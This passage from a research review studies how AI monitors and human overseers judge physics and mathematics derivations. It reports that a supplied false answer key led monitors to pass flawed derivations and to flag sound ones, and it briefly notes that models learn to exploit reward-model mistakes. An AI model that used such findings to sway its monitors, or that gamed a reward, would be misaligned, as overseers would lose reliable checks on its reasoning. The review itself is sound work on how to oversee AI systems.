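| Derivations | Without the answer | With the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, false step | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, false step | 52% | 44% |
| Right answer, no false step | 35% | 24% |

Having the answer raised a monitor's recall, the share of flawed derivations it flags, by 0.299 when the derivation's answer was wrong. When the derivation's answer was right, recall changed by −0.083, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.196 to +0.030. Having the answer therefore did not detectably help when a monitor had to read the steps to find the flaw, though the interval is too wide to show that it hurt.

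When the monitors had the answer, they flagged fewer of the derivations with right answers, both flawed and sound. The average rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.45 without the answer and 0.54 with it. These figures are rough because the monitors differed greatly, but they suggest the answer mainly made the monitors more lenient. Believing a conclusion similarly made the average reader of syllogisms more lenient.

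In 88% of readings without the answer, the monitors caught the two errors that the argument depended on, compared with 56% of readings with the answer. The drop is worrying, but it comes from only two derivations.

Having the answer did help the monitors locate errors. They identified the first false step in 26% of flawed derivations without the answer and 38% with it, and some improvement remained after a correction for lucky guesses. With the answer, they also more often flagged a step that came after the first false one (35% of the time, up from 21%). They may have worked backwards from a conclusion they knew to be wrong, but the experiment can't confirm this.

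In another condition, the monitors judged each derivation before seeing the correct answer, and could then revise their verdict. They located errors best in this condition, naming the exact step 42% of the time. Of the derivations they had initially passed, they flagged 94% of those with wrong answers once they saw the correct answer, but only 18% of the flawed ones with right answers.

An overseer who tests monitors with the answer supplied could badly misjudge how well they check reasoning. Qwen3-32B, a fairly weak model, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.528 without the answer. With the answer, it caught 96% of the flawed derivations with wrong answers, nearly as many as Claude Fable 5 (99%).

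### Changing only the supplied answer

Comparing right-answer and wrong-answer derivations has a weakness: the two groups may contain different kinds of error. The researchers therefore ran a second test with seven of the monitors, keeping each derivation fixed and changing only the answer they gave them as "known correct".

They took 82 derivations that ended in a wrong answer and supplied that same wrong answer as the correct one. The share that the monitors flagged fell by 0.659 compared with the true answer, and by 0.389 compared with no answer. The two monitors that had read best without the answer were not protected:

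| Monitor | No answer | True answer | Derivation's own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 99% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83% | 98% | 19% |

The false answer also led monitors to pass derivations whose errors they had identified without it. In 177 readings, a monitor given no answer named the exact first false step. The same monitors passed the same derivations in 2 of these cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the matching false answer.

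The researchers then took 50 sound derivations and gave the monitors another model's wrong answer to the same question, presented as correct. The share of derivations that the monitors flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor marked a step in the middle of the derivation as wrong rather than the conclusion, although the labels recorded no error at that step.

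Because the derivation was identical each time, the supplied answer must have caused these changes. Sun and colleagues' experiments on answer confirmation suggest a similar effect in AI graders, but those graders worked out the answer themselves.

Some of the same researchers had seen a similar effect when AI models marked physics answers. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. Without a solution to mark against, the models' combined mark was off by an average of 12.7% of the available marks. The error fell to 8.3% with the official solution and rose to 31.6% with a deliberately corrupted one. The models were told to mark strictly against the solution, so part of this effect comes from following instructions. They still ranked the answers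 in much the same order as the human markers.

### When it makes sense to trust the key

A monitor can reasonably rely on a trusted answer key, since a wrong answer proves that the derivation contains an error. Agreement with a correct key also lowers the probability of a false step, from 45% to 16% in this set. A monitor that flags a sound derivation because the key is wrong is drawing a reasonable inference from false information.

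Whether that agreement should outweigh an apparent error depends on how well the monitor reads. Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of flawed derivations and 4% of sound ones without the answer. Suppose it catches false steps just as often when the answer is right. If it flags a derivation and then learns that the answer is right, the probability that the derivation contains a false step is

$$\frac{0.16 \times 0.73}{0.16 \times 0.73 + 0.84 \times 0.04} = 0.78$$

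Claude Fable 5 should therefore usually keep its flag. The average monitor flagged 52% of flawed derivations with right answers and 35% of sound ones, for which the same calculation gives only 0.22. A monitor that reads this poorly is usually right to defer to the key. But Claude Fable 5 also deferred, since its flag rate fell from 83% to 19% when the key matched the wrong answer. It gave the key more weight than its reading ability justified, at least if false alarms and missed errors are equally bad.

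A judge's ability also affects what it gains from seeing the reasoning. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked AI judges whether answers were correct, with and without showing them the reasoning. In one set of factual questions, only 23% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B, a weak judge, accepted 58% of the answers without the reasoning and 88% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43% to 19% when it saw the reasoning, and its verdicts became more accurate. On questions that required combining several facts, however, seeing the reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 reject more right answers and lowered its accuracy.

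How much to trust an answer key should also depend on how it was made. The physics researchers closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the official answer wrong or physically defective in 16. They corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions they used. Without these corrections, the correlation between matching the key and reasoning soundly would have been about 0.64 instead of 0.81, assuming that the faulty answers were spread evenly and matched none of the models' answers.

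Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found even more problems in the same exam. Physicists examined 98 questions on which a grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. They blamed a faulty question or official answer in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in only 8. Faulty questions are overrepresented in this sample because the researchers chose cases where a strong model disagreed with the official answer. But an overseer has to decide which to believe in exactly these cases, and on this exam the overseer should suspect the official answer first.

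AI judges do not always defer to an answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the official answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told AI judges to grade responses against them. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at this task fell from 96% to 36%. It often rejected responses that matched the supplied answer, apparently because that answer contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only about two points. How much a judge relies on the key thus depends partly on its existing knowledge and partly on how closely it follows instructions. On hard physics questions, a judge is less likely to have its own answer that could override the key.

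### How reliably people find errors

The case for giving weight to the steps depends on whether people can read them accurately. In a pilot for the physics experiment, six annotators independently labelled the same 18 derivations. The table shows how often two annotators agreed:

| Question | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 0.930 |
| Does the derivation contain an error? | 0.859 |
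| Which step is the first error? | 0.434 |
| Which step, give or take one? | 0.643 |

People thus read process cues less reliably than outcome cues, so the process deserves somewhat less weight than its validity alone would suggest. Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of how much less. If each annotator mislabels a derivation with probability $e$, independently of the others, two annotators agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. An agreement of 0.859 on whether there is an error then means each annotator is right about 92% of the time.

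Suppose that such a reader, who doesn't know the answer, finds an error. With the shares of sound and flawed derivations in the main experiment, the probability that the derivation is flawed is 90%. If the reader then learns that the answer is right, it should fall to

$$\frac{0.16 \times 0.92}{0.16 \times 0.92 + 0.84 \times 0.08} = 0.69$$

A correct final answer is a good reason to recheck a suspected error in the derivation, but not to dismiss it. This estimate may overstate the readers' accuracy, because annotators who overlook the same thing will agree and still be wrong.

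Annotators often agreed that a derivation contained an error but disagreed about where it was. Much of the disagreement in the pilot concerned exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and abandons it. For 79% of derivations in the main experiment, the physicists' labels matched those from the AI debate on whether there was an error. When both labels identified a false step, it was the same step 51% of the time. An overseer who only has to accept or reject a derivation can tolerate disagreement about the error's location, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reward or penalise individual steps.

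The mathematicians in Zheng and colleagues' study had similar trouble. This is how often the first three experts agreed on the label straight away:

| Problems | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The real agreement was lower, since the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of the five experts agreed on a label. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise but hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The annotators for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a collection of step labels for harder mathematics, also had official solutions, and the work still took more than 500 hours. These labels therefore don't show how well experts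 find errors without the answer.

Formal proofs avoid such disagreements. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a simple logical language, so that a program could check each proof and identify the first substantive error. A physics derivation is harder to check this way because someone still has to judge whether its modelling choices are reasonable, such as treating friction as small enough to ignore.

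### What carries over to human judges

The correlation of 0.81 and the count of 24 flawed derivations with right answers are properties of the derivations, so they would be the same if a human were judging. The effects of the supplied answers (+0.299, −0.083, −0.659 and +0.580) describe how particular AI models behaved, so they can't be used to estimate cue utilization in people.

Human experts might rely on an answer key less than the monitors did, because a physicist who has found a false equation can check it by hand and may refuse to drop the objection. They might also rely on it more, especially in an unfamiliar subfield or late in a long day of marking. Physicists labelled the derivations, but the researchers did not compare the physicists' judgments with and without the answer, so the labels don't show which is true.

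The closest evidence about people comes from translation, and it is disputed. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference bias in monolingual machine translation evaluation*, found that a reference translation strongly biased people grading machine translations. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, challenged that conclusion. Even a settled result about translation would be a poor guide to physics, because a derivation that contradicts a correct answer must contain an error, while a good translation need not resemble the reference. Researchers could test the effect on physicists directly by giving them the same derivations with the same altered keys.

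## Training and instructions that could shift the weight toward reasoning

An overseer who relies too much on the answer might learn to weigh the evidence better. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1960s. Participants typically make dozens of predictions from the same few cues, get some form of feedback, then predict again. The tasks involved things like baseball results and medical diagnoses, so the findings suggest what might work for overseers of AI but don't show that it would.

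### How well people weigh cues

Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis brings most of this research together. The version published in 2008 covers 249 task environments from 86 papers. The detailed figures below come from their 2007 working paper, which covers 259 environments and almost 320,000 individual judgments. Mean achievement was 0.55, and mean matching (G) was 0.81.

These averages overstate how well people do without practice. Most of the environments let participants practise, and Karelaia and Hogarth counted only the last block of trials. Where people had no chance to learn, matching averaged 0.70 and achievement 0.44, compared with 0.85 and 0.60 where they could learn. (The published version puts the no-practice figures at 0.63 and 0.41.) A separate review of 29 studies, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, found a mean achievement of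 0.42, ranging from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professions. An overseer who grades reasoning traces and never learns which ones were flawed is in the no-practice condition.

Matching also depends on the task. It averaged 0.88 with two or three cues but 0.71 with more, and a long trace contains far more than three. It was highest (0.91) when the correct weights were equal, and lower (0.80) when the correct weight for each cue was greater than those of all the lesser cues combined. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people bring simple expectations to a task and do best when those expectations fit it. If overseers start by weighting the answer and the steps equally, the harm may be small. In the invented example that introduced the lens model equation, equal weights lowered achievement by only 0.07.

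Expertise did not help people choose better weights. Experts' matching averaged 0.68, compared with 0.83 for novices, but experts also faced less predictable tasks. After adjusting for this, Karelaia and Hogarth found no difference in matching, although experts applied their weights more consistently. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, point out that the comparison did not account for differences between fields. These differences can be large. In one study they list, advertising staff predicted a magazine's advertising page sales with an achievement of 0.75. In another, three pathologists' ratings of a cancer's severity from biopsy slides had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived.

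The meta-analysis may also understate what expertise adds to reading a derivation. In most of the environments, the experimenters supplied the value of every cue, so participants only had to combine them. An overseer must first find the false step, which takes knowledge of the subject.

In tasks with more than three cues, people who had to work out the cue values themselves matched the environment better than people who received them (0.80 against 0.67), but were less consistent (0.75 against 0.83). This could be a reason to have overseers look for errors before software points any out, though the evidence is weak because the two sets of tasks differed in other ways.

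People apply their weights inconsistently, so a formula that applies a judge's own weights the same way every time usually outperforms the judge. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that such formulas would have a mean achievement of 0.64 in these environments, compared with 0.55 for the judges. A reward model, which developers train to predict human verdicts and then use to train other models, works similarly. It can average out overseers' inconsistency, but it will also copy any excess weight they give to the answer.

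### Three kinds of feedback

To change the weights themselves, researchers have tried three main kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback gives the true value of the criterion after each judgment. Cognitive feedback describes the judge's own weights. Task information describes how each cue really relates to the criterion. The table shows what each would mean for the invented overseer who gives the answer a weight of 0.8 and the steps 0.3, when the best weights are the reverse:

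| Feedback | What the overseer would learn |
|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | The reasoning you just approved was flawed. |
| Cognitive feedback | Your verdicts follow the answer (0.8) more than the steps (0.3). |
| Task information | Soundness follows the steps (0.8) more than the answer (0.3). |

In Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis, only task information reliably improved learning. They measured learning by the gain in $G \times R_s$, the product of matching and consistency, between the first and last blocks of trials:

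| Feedback | Environments | Starting level | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcome feedback | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive feedback | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

These raw gains are hard to interpret. Participants who received task information gained the most, but they started lowest, which left them more room to improve, and finished no higher than the others. Some environments also combined several kinds of feedback. After adjusting for starting level and other task features, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information added 0.08 to 0.12 to the gain, while outcome and cognitive feedback had no significant effect. When they analysed gains in achievement instead, no kind of feedback had a significant effect.

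A randomized experiment provides clearer evidence. In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) had 133 undergraduates predict how many games major league baseball teams would win, and then again a week later. Before the second round, one group received task information, one learned about their own weights, and one received both. A fourth group received both and also learned how well their judgments fitted the task. A fifth group received no information.

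All three groups that received task information did better than the group with no feedback. Students who were told only about their own weights did no better than those with no feedback, and adding this information to task information did not help further. The groups did not differ in how understandable or helpful they found the feedback, so asking the students would not have revealed which kind worked.

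Balzer, Hammer and colleagues ran a follow-up with 323 students, *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (1994), and again found that people needed task information to improve. Showing the feedback as graphs instead of numbers, or explaining it at greater length, made little difference. Similarly, Schröppel's readers found the rewritten traces easier to use but did not judge them more accurately.

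Cognitive feedback may have failed because knowing how you weight cues helps only if you know how you should weight them. A student who learns that one statistic dominates her predictions can't tell whether that is a mistake. Some overseers may be better able to use such feedback, because many people who say that outcomes should not count still let them affect their ratings, and evidence of this might persuade them to change. The baseball experiments did not test people who already knew which cue to ignore.

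Information given to overseers about the task also needs care, because an accurate average can encourage them to judge reasoning by its answer. An overseer who learned only that right answers and error-free reasoning had a correlation of 0.81 in the physics derivations would have good reason to rely on answers more. It would be more useful to tell overseers that 16% of the derivations with right answers contained a false step, and that only reading the steps could reveal which ones. Producing such a figure requires careful labeling of a sample of derivations, and the figure may not hold for another model or subject.

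The way a task describes its cues also matters. Adelman (1981) varied how well a task's content suggested the true relations between the cues and the criterion. When the content suggested nothing about those relations, people reached higher achievement with cognitive feedback than with outcome feedback, even when the cues predicted the criterion perfectly. Researchers at that time often counted task information as part of cognitive feedback. The content of an overseer's task suggests a great deal, because the label "correct answer" sounds like strong evidence for everything above it.

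### When overseers learn only whether the answer was right

Checking an answer usually takes much less work than checking a derivation, so an organisation may train its overseers by telling them only whether each answer was right. This resembles outcome feedback, but it rewards overseers for predicting whether the answer is correct when they should be judging whether the reasoning is sound.

Suppose that an organisation trains overseers on the 237 physics derivations. It counts a verdict as correct if the overseer approves a derivation with a right answer or rejects one with a wrong answer. An overseer who ignores the steps and checks the answer against a key will score 100%. Another overseer reads perfectly and rejects every derivation with a false step. This overseer's score is

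$$\frac{130 + 83}{237} = 90\%$$

The second overseer loses marks only on the 24 derivations with a right answer and a false step, and would have to stop reporting those errors to score higher. The training would therefore penalise the overseer for the judgments that an answer key can't provide. How quickly people would respond to this incentive is unknown, but long training of this kind could easily entrench their reliance on answers.

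True outcome feedback on whether the reasoning was sound would remove this incentive, but overseers might learn from it slowly. A trainee who went by the answer alone would be corrected fewer than two times in 100 on Imran and Bulathwela's school mathematics responses and about ten times in 100 on the physics derivations. The trainee would also learn only that the verdict was wrong, not which cue had misled them. Karelaia and Hogarth review earlier research which found that outcome feedback helps in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones, where it may even hinder learning.

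A trainer could speed up learning by including more derivations that have false steps but right answers. But this would lead overseers to expect errors more often. In Dube, Rotello and Heit's experiment with abstract arguments, people who expected most arguments to be invalid accepted fewer of them, whether valid or not. Overseers who train on many flawed derivations may also reject too much sound work afterwards, unless the trainer tells them how common flaws are in ordinary use.

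In Karelaia and Hogarth's results, practice seemed to help most when the cues were highly correlated. In those environments, $G \times R_s$ averaged 0.83 with practice and 0.46 without. With uncorrelated cues, it was about the same either way (0.73 and 0.72). This would be encouraging for overseers, whose two kinds of cue usually agree, but the comparison for highly correlated cues rests on only 25 environments, and different people did different tasks with and without practice.

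High matching is also easier to reach when cues are correlated, as they are in the invented example. A trainee could therefore improve greatly by this measure and still approve flawed derivations with right answers. Trainers need to check separately how trainees judge those derivations to know whether the training has worked.

### Telling overseers how the machine judges

Feedback can also describe the machine that the overseer is checking. *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (Seong and Bisantz, 2008) tested such feedback with people identifying aircraft. An automated aid combined several measurements into an estimate that participants could use in their own judgments. The researchers varied the aid's quality and whether participants received information about it based on the lens model.

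Participants with this information made significantly better judgments than those without it, and could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust also matched the aid's quality more closely. The result fits the findings on task information, since a machine's estimate is itself a cue and the participants were learning how much weight to give it.

*Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012), a chapter on the same line of research, describes how people could receive such information in advance. The information can cover both how a machine uses the cues (its judgment policy) and how well it performs. An overseer of AI could use both kinds. For example, an overseer who delegates grading to GPT-5 might learn how often it approves flawed solutions with right answers, and would then have good reason to read some of the solutions it approved.

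Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment knew only that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. A record of its accuracy by topic might also have helped them, because it would have given them a reason to doubt some answers more than others.

The comparison with aircraft identification has limits. The participants identified aircraft, which is closer to judging whether an answer is right than whether the reasoning behind it is sound. Better-calibrated trust in a machine's estimates could even lead people to read its reasoning less. A language model also has no short list of fixed weights that an overseer could learn. Developers can measure how often it makes certain errors on certain kinds of problem, but these rates change with each new version.

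### Answering for the process or the result

Organisations can also hold overseers accountable for how they reach their decisions (process accountability) rather than for how those decisions turn out (outcome accountability). Later researchers cite Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's 1996 work on both kinds as evidence that outcome accountability discourages complex thinking. Many scholars of decision making have since recommended process accountability.

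De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, questioned whether process accountability is always better than outcome accountability. They ran three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. When each cue added a fixed amount to the criterion, whatever the values of the others, people judged better if they had to answer for their process than if they had to answer for their outcomes. Process accountability gave no such advantage in more complex tasks, where the effect of one cue depended on another.

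De Langhe and colleagues argue that process accountability improves one way of judging, which is to work out how much each cue counts and add up the contributions. This works only when the cues' effects are additive. When the cues interact, people do better to judge a case as a whole, for example by comparing it with cases they remember, and process accountability does not improve this kind of judgment. In two of the studies, the effect of accountability also depended on people's analytical intelligence and thinking style.

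Overseers face both kinds of task. Taking off one point for each error is additive, but judging whether an argument supports its conclusion depends on how the steps fit together. A false equation may invalidate the argument if the conclusion depends on it, but does no harm if the model abandoned that approach. If de Langhe and colleagues' finding applies to overseers, process accountability could help them add up errors without helping them decide which ones matter.

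Their experiments compared the two kinds of accountability with each other, so the advantage in simple tasks could mean that process accountability helps or that outcome accountability harms. A later article, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017), reports its finding in the title. If having to explain oneself does little, most of the practical benefit may come from not judging overseers by results.

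Evidence from business is more favorable. *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) describes an eye-tracking experiment on how people choose which projects to fund. A focus on process led to better decisions than a focus on outcomes and more often produced the best results. But van Rinsum warns that process accountability can bring information overload, in which people concentrate on unimportant details. An overseer who must show careful work might report clumsy phrases in a trace and miss the step that fails.

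Process accountability concerns the overseer's process, which is easy to confuse with the model's. An overseer who writes "I compared the final answer with the key and it matched" has described a clear and honest procedure, but one that ignores the model's reasoning. To shift weight toward the reasoning steps, an organisation would have to ask for a justification that mentions them. For example, it could ask overseers which step the conclusion depends on most and how they checked it.

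Few organisations will use process accountability alone. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2015) notes that most systems combine it with outcome accountability. An overseer may have to document every check but be blamed only when an approved answer turns out to be wrong. That overseer has a strong reason to guard against wrong answers and much less reason to look for flawed reasoning behind right ones.

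### Labelling one step at a time

A more direct approach is to have the overseer label each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, rather than give one verdict on the whole. Developers of language models adopted this method to produce training data, and two early studies made it well known. Both used models now long out of date.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training a model on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K: outcome-based training, which rewards right final answers, and process-based training, which uses feedback on the steps. The two methods led to similar rates of wrong answers, although outcome-based training needed less labelling. But getting sound steps required either feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it.

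"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" reports lowering the rate of wrong answers from 16.8%, the previous best, to 12.7%. Among solutions with right answers, the share with flawed reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. Someone who counted only right answers would have missed this second, much larger improvement.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the harder MATH problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels, then used it to choose the best of many attempted solutions to each problem. The chosen solution had the right answer for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

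Lightman and colleagues counted a choice as successful if its final answer was right, so this comparison does not show how often the chosen solutions contained flawed reasoning. They also gave their labellers many convincing solutions with wrong answers, because these exposed the reward model's mistakes. This was an efficient way to improve the choice of answers, but it probably left the reward model with fewer examples of flawed reasoning that reached right answers.

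Both studies measured how the labels affected models. Neither tested whether labelling steps changes how much weight people give to the answer, which would require similar people to grade the same solutions with and without labelling the steps. The fall from 14.0% to 3.4% was measured in solutions written by a model, so it doesn't estimate how many more flaws human overseers would catch.

Having to label every step may well affect how people judge reasoning. They can't approve a solution after looking only at its last line, and they have to report on the process cues one at a time instead of weighing them against the answer. But a labeller who knows the answer is right may still read each step leniently. Labellers can also find it hard to say where an error is, as the low agreement between annotators of the physics derivations showed.

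Labellers who judge individual steps can also miss an omission. In Sun and colleagues' bicycle problem, the statements on either side of the missing step are true, so a labeller who checks only whether each statement is true will accept them. To catch the omission, the labeller has to check whether each step follows from the earlier ones.

Results from 2025 and 2026 on step-level training are more mixed. DeepSeek-R1's developers listed step-level rewards among their unsuccessful attempts in their 2025 report. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to decide whether a step was correct, and they warned that models learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. They mainly rewarded right answers instead.

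Automatic labelling creates another problem. The method Sun and colleagues described in 2026 scores a step by whether a model can still reach the right answer from it. Such labels take little effort to produce, but they make the judgment of each step depend on the answer, which step labelling was supposed to prevent.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* had more success in 2025 with a different approach, a reward model that scores a whole solution against a rubric listing what a sound solution to that particular problem needs. Compared with training on answers alone, this reduced the models' unsupported jumps to a right result by 71%. The share of problems from a 2024 competition that a model solved correctly with verified reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

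A human overseer could use the same kind of rubric. For the bicycle problem, it would include subtracting the last 15 miles, so the overseer would be more likely to notice if that step were missing. A rubric also gives the overseer task information by specifying which parts of the reasoning matter. But someone has to write one for each problem, which requires knowing what a sound solution looks like, and a rigid rubric could lead overseers to reject a valid method that its author did not foresee. The 2025 results show what rubrics can do for a model's reasoning, but their effect on human judges still needs to be tested separately.

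## A study design that would measure the weights

No published study appears to have fitted both sides of the lens model to people's judgments of AI reasoning. Such a study would need solutions whose soundness the researchers know, people's judgments of each one, and enough variety in the answers and steps to separate the weight of the answer from the weight of the steps. Sun and colleagues' arithmetic experiment had no solutions with sound reasoning and a wrong answer. Park and colleagues varied the verdict and the reasoning separately, but they used moral questions, which have no answer key.

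### The nearest precedents

Researchers who study applied judgment often model only how a judge's verdicts depend on the cues. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, call this a single-system design. A double-system design also measures how the cues relate to the criterion, so it can show whether the judge follows the right cues.

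In the first experiment of *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of online workers scored the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides by language models. Another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. The researchers regressed the scores on the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's score the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less. Four kinds of error received no weight, but they were also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of the texts, so the regression gives little evidence of how people would treat them.

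In their second experiment, the researchers told models to write either assertively or cautiously. They also added an estimate of the true error rates, which they made by carefully checking a sample of the texts. The workers missed more factual errors in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Tone therefore misled the workers, but the texts contained no derivations, so the experiment doesn't show how people weigh reasoning steps.

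*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used software to find the cues. The software learned the features on which pairs of AI responses most consistently differed, and a language model described each feature in words. The researchers then regressed people's choices between the responses on these features, holding length constant. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between models, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and formatting such as headings and lists raised it by 19.

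The questions that matter most here have objectively correct answers, as in mathematics and coding. Movva and colleagues left these out, partly because correctness might dominate people's choices. They also point out that choices can't reveal a preference about a feature if the paired responses never differ on it. Similarly, if right answers always came with sound reasoning, ratings could not show whether people were rewarding the answers or the reasoning.

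Chen and colleagues fitted a single-system model to 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people, comparing responses to the same prompt. Of the twelve text features they measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. They also used the number of figures and names in a response as a measure of its factual content, but this measure had almost no relation to how factual people found the response. An experimenter who plants a flaw likewise needs to check that people see it as a flaw.

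The closest study of trust is *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026). They registered their plan in advance and had 418 British adults each judge 15 of an AI system's predictions about skin lesions. They compared people's trust with objective measures such as the system's accuracy on the cases each person had seen. Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

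Each person saw one of five sets of cases. The set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the objective measures, but only about 6% of the variation in trust itself. Much of the 31% may therefore reflect differences in the system's accuracy between the sets, which would change the gap even if everyone's trust stayed the same. The study also used the quality of the predictions as its criterion, so it offers a way to compare trust with performance but does not measure whether people noticed bad reasoning.

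### Crossing the answer with the reasoning

The missing experiment would combine right and wrong answers with sound and flawed reasoning in equal numbers. All four combinations can come from one problem. Suppose the question asks for the perimeter of a garden that is 3 metres by 6 metres, which is 18 metres. The area happens to be 18 square metres, so someone who multiplies the sides by mistake gets the right number:

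| Steps | Final line: 18 | Final line: 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 6 = 9, and 2 × 9 = 18 | Sound, right answer | Sound, wrong answer |
| 3 × 6 = 18 | Flawed, right answer | Flawed, wrong answer |

Sound reasoning with a wrong answer is the unusual combination. In the table, it comes from a copying slip, where the steps give 18 but the last line reports 16. Graders may reasonably disagree about whether such a slip is a flaw in the reasoning. Sun and colleagues gave their graders one worked example with a slip in the last calculation. The guidance describes the student's reasoning as correct but gives 2 points out of 3, a score the researchers would have counted as finding a flaw. Researchers running the new experiment would have to tell graders to judge the reasoning only by the steps before the final line.

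A false premise is another way to build this combination. The solution stays the same, with a final answer of 18, but the overseer learns from a note that someone measured the garden wrongly and its longer side is really 7 metres. The true perimeter is then 20 metres, so the answer is wrong even though the steps follow from the question. The note accounts for the wrong answer, much as the stated death rate accounted for the failed operation in Baron and Hershey's study. An overseer who still marks the steps down is letting the outcome affect their judgment of the process.

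Using both methods guards against the weaknesses of each. A copying slip makes the last line contradict the steps, so people may react to the contradiction as well as to the wrong answer. A false premise avoids the contradiction, but people may blame the solver for not questioning the measurement. If both methods give similar results, the wrong answer itself probably caused them.

The experimenters would also randomly assign each participant to one of three conditions:

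- **Hidden:** the final result is blank wherever it appears.
- **Shown:** the result is visible, but nothing says whether it is right.
- **Certified:** the result is visible, and a trusted source gives the correct answer.

Comparing the hidden and shown conditions would measure the effect of seeing an answer, and comparing the shown and certified conditions would measure the effect of knowing whether it is right. The hidden condition also provides a check, because the two sound solutions in the table are identical without their final results, as are the two flawed ones. Any difference between the verdicts within a pair must therefore be due to chance or a mistake in the procedure.

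Each participant should see only one version of a problem, because people who see two may try to be consistent. All participants should be told that, in this set, sound reasoning is as common with wrong answers as with right ones. Otherwise, those who rely on the answer could be applying what they know about ordinary solutions, where a right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning. The problems should range from ones participants can solve to ones whose solutions they can follow but not produce, since people may rely on the answer more when they can't work it out themselves.

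### Asking for separate verdicts

Researchers can't tell from a single grade whether an overseer misjudged the reasoning or was grading something else. Participants should therefore judge separately whether the final answer is right, whether the steps support it, and whether the solution is fit for a stated use. The use might be copying one figure into a report, or letting the same model handle similar problems unsupervised.

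People may not judge qualities separately even when asked about each one. Ventura and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, and the three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. Hosking and colleagues found that workers reported more factual errors in a text when they saw it next to a prompt for a different text. The mismatch didn't change whether the facts were true, so a poor general impression probably affected the rating.

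To limit this, the experimenters could give worked examples in which the three verdicts differ, such as a sound solution with a copying error. They could also have another group answer only the question about the steps. If that group's verdicts depend less on the final answer, the other questions have influenced how people judge the steps.

At the end, after giving their verdicts, participants should mark the first step they think is wrong, if any. Asking earlier would prompt them to look for errors. Their answers would help distinguish people who missed the flaw from people who noticed it but thought it didn't matter. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in tests of language models, where a model may correctly identify which of two sources has the better record, yet barely change its decision when the experimenters swap the records.

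### The regression

For the verdict on the steps, the researchers would fit this equation in each condition:

$$P(\text{"sound"}) = \Phi(\beta_0 + \beta_A A + \beta_P P + \beta_{AP} AP + u_i + w_j)$$

$A$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $P$ is 1 for sound steps and −1 for flawed ones. The equation has the same form as the one for belief bias, but adds $u_i$ to account for how lenient or strict each participant is and $w_j$ for how easy or hard each problem is.

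| Coefficient | What it would show |
|---|---|
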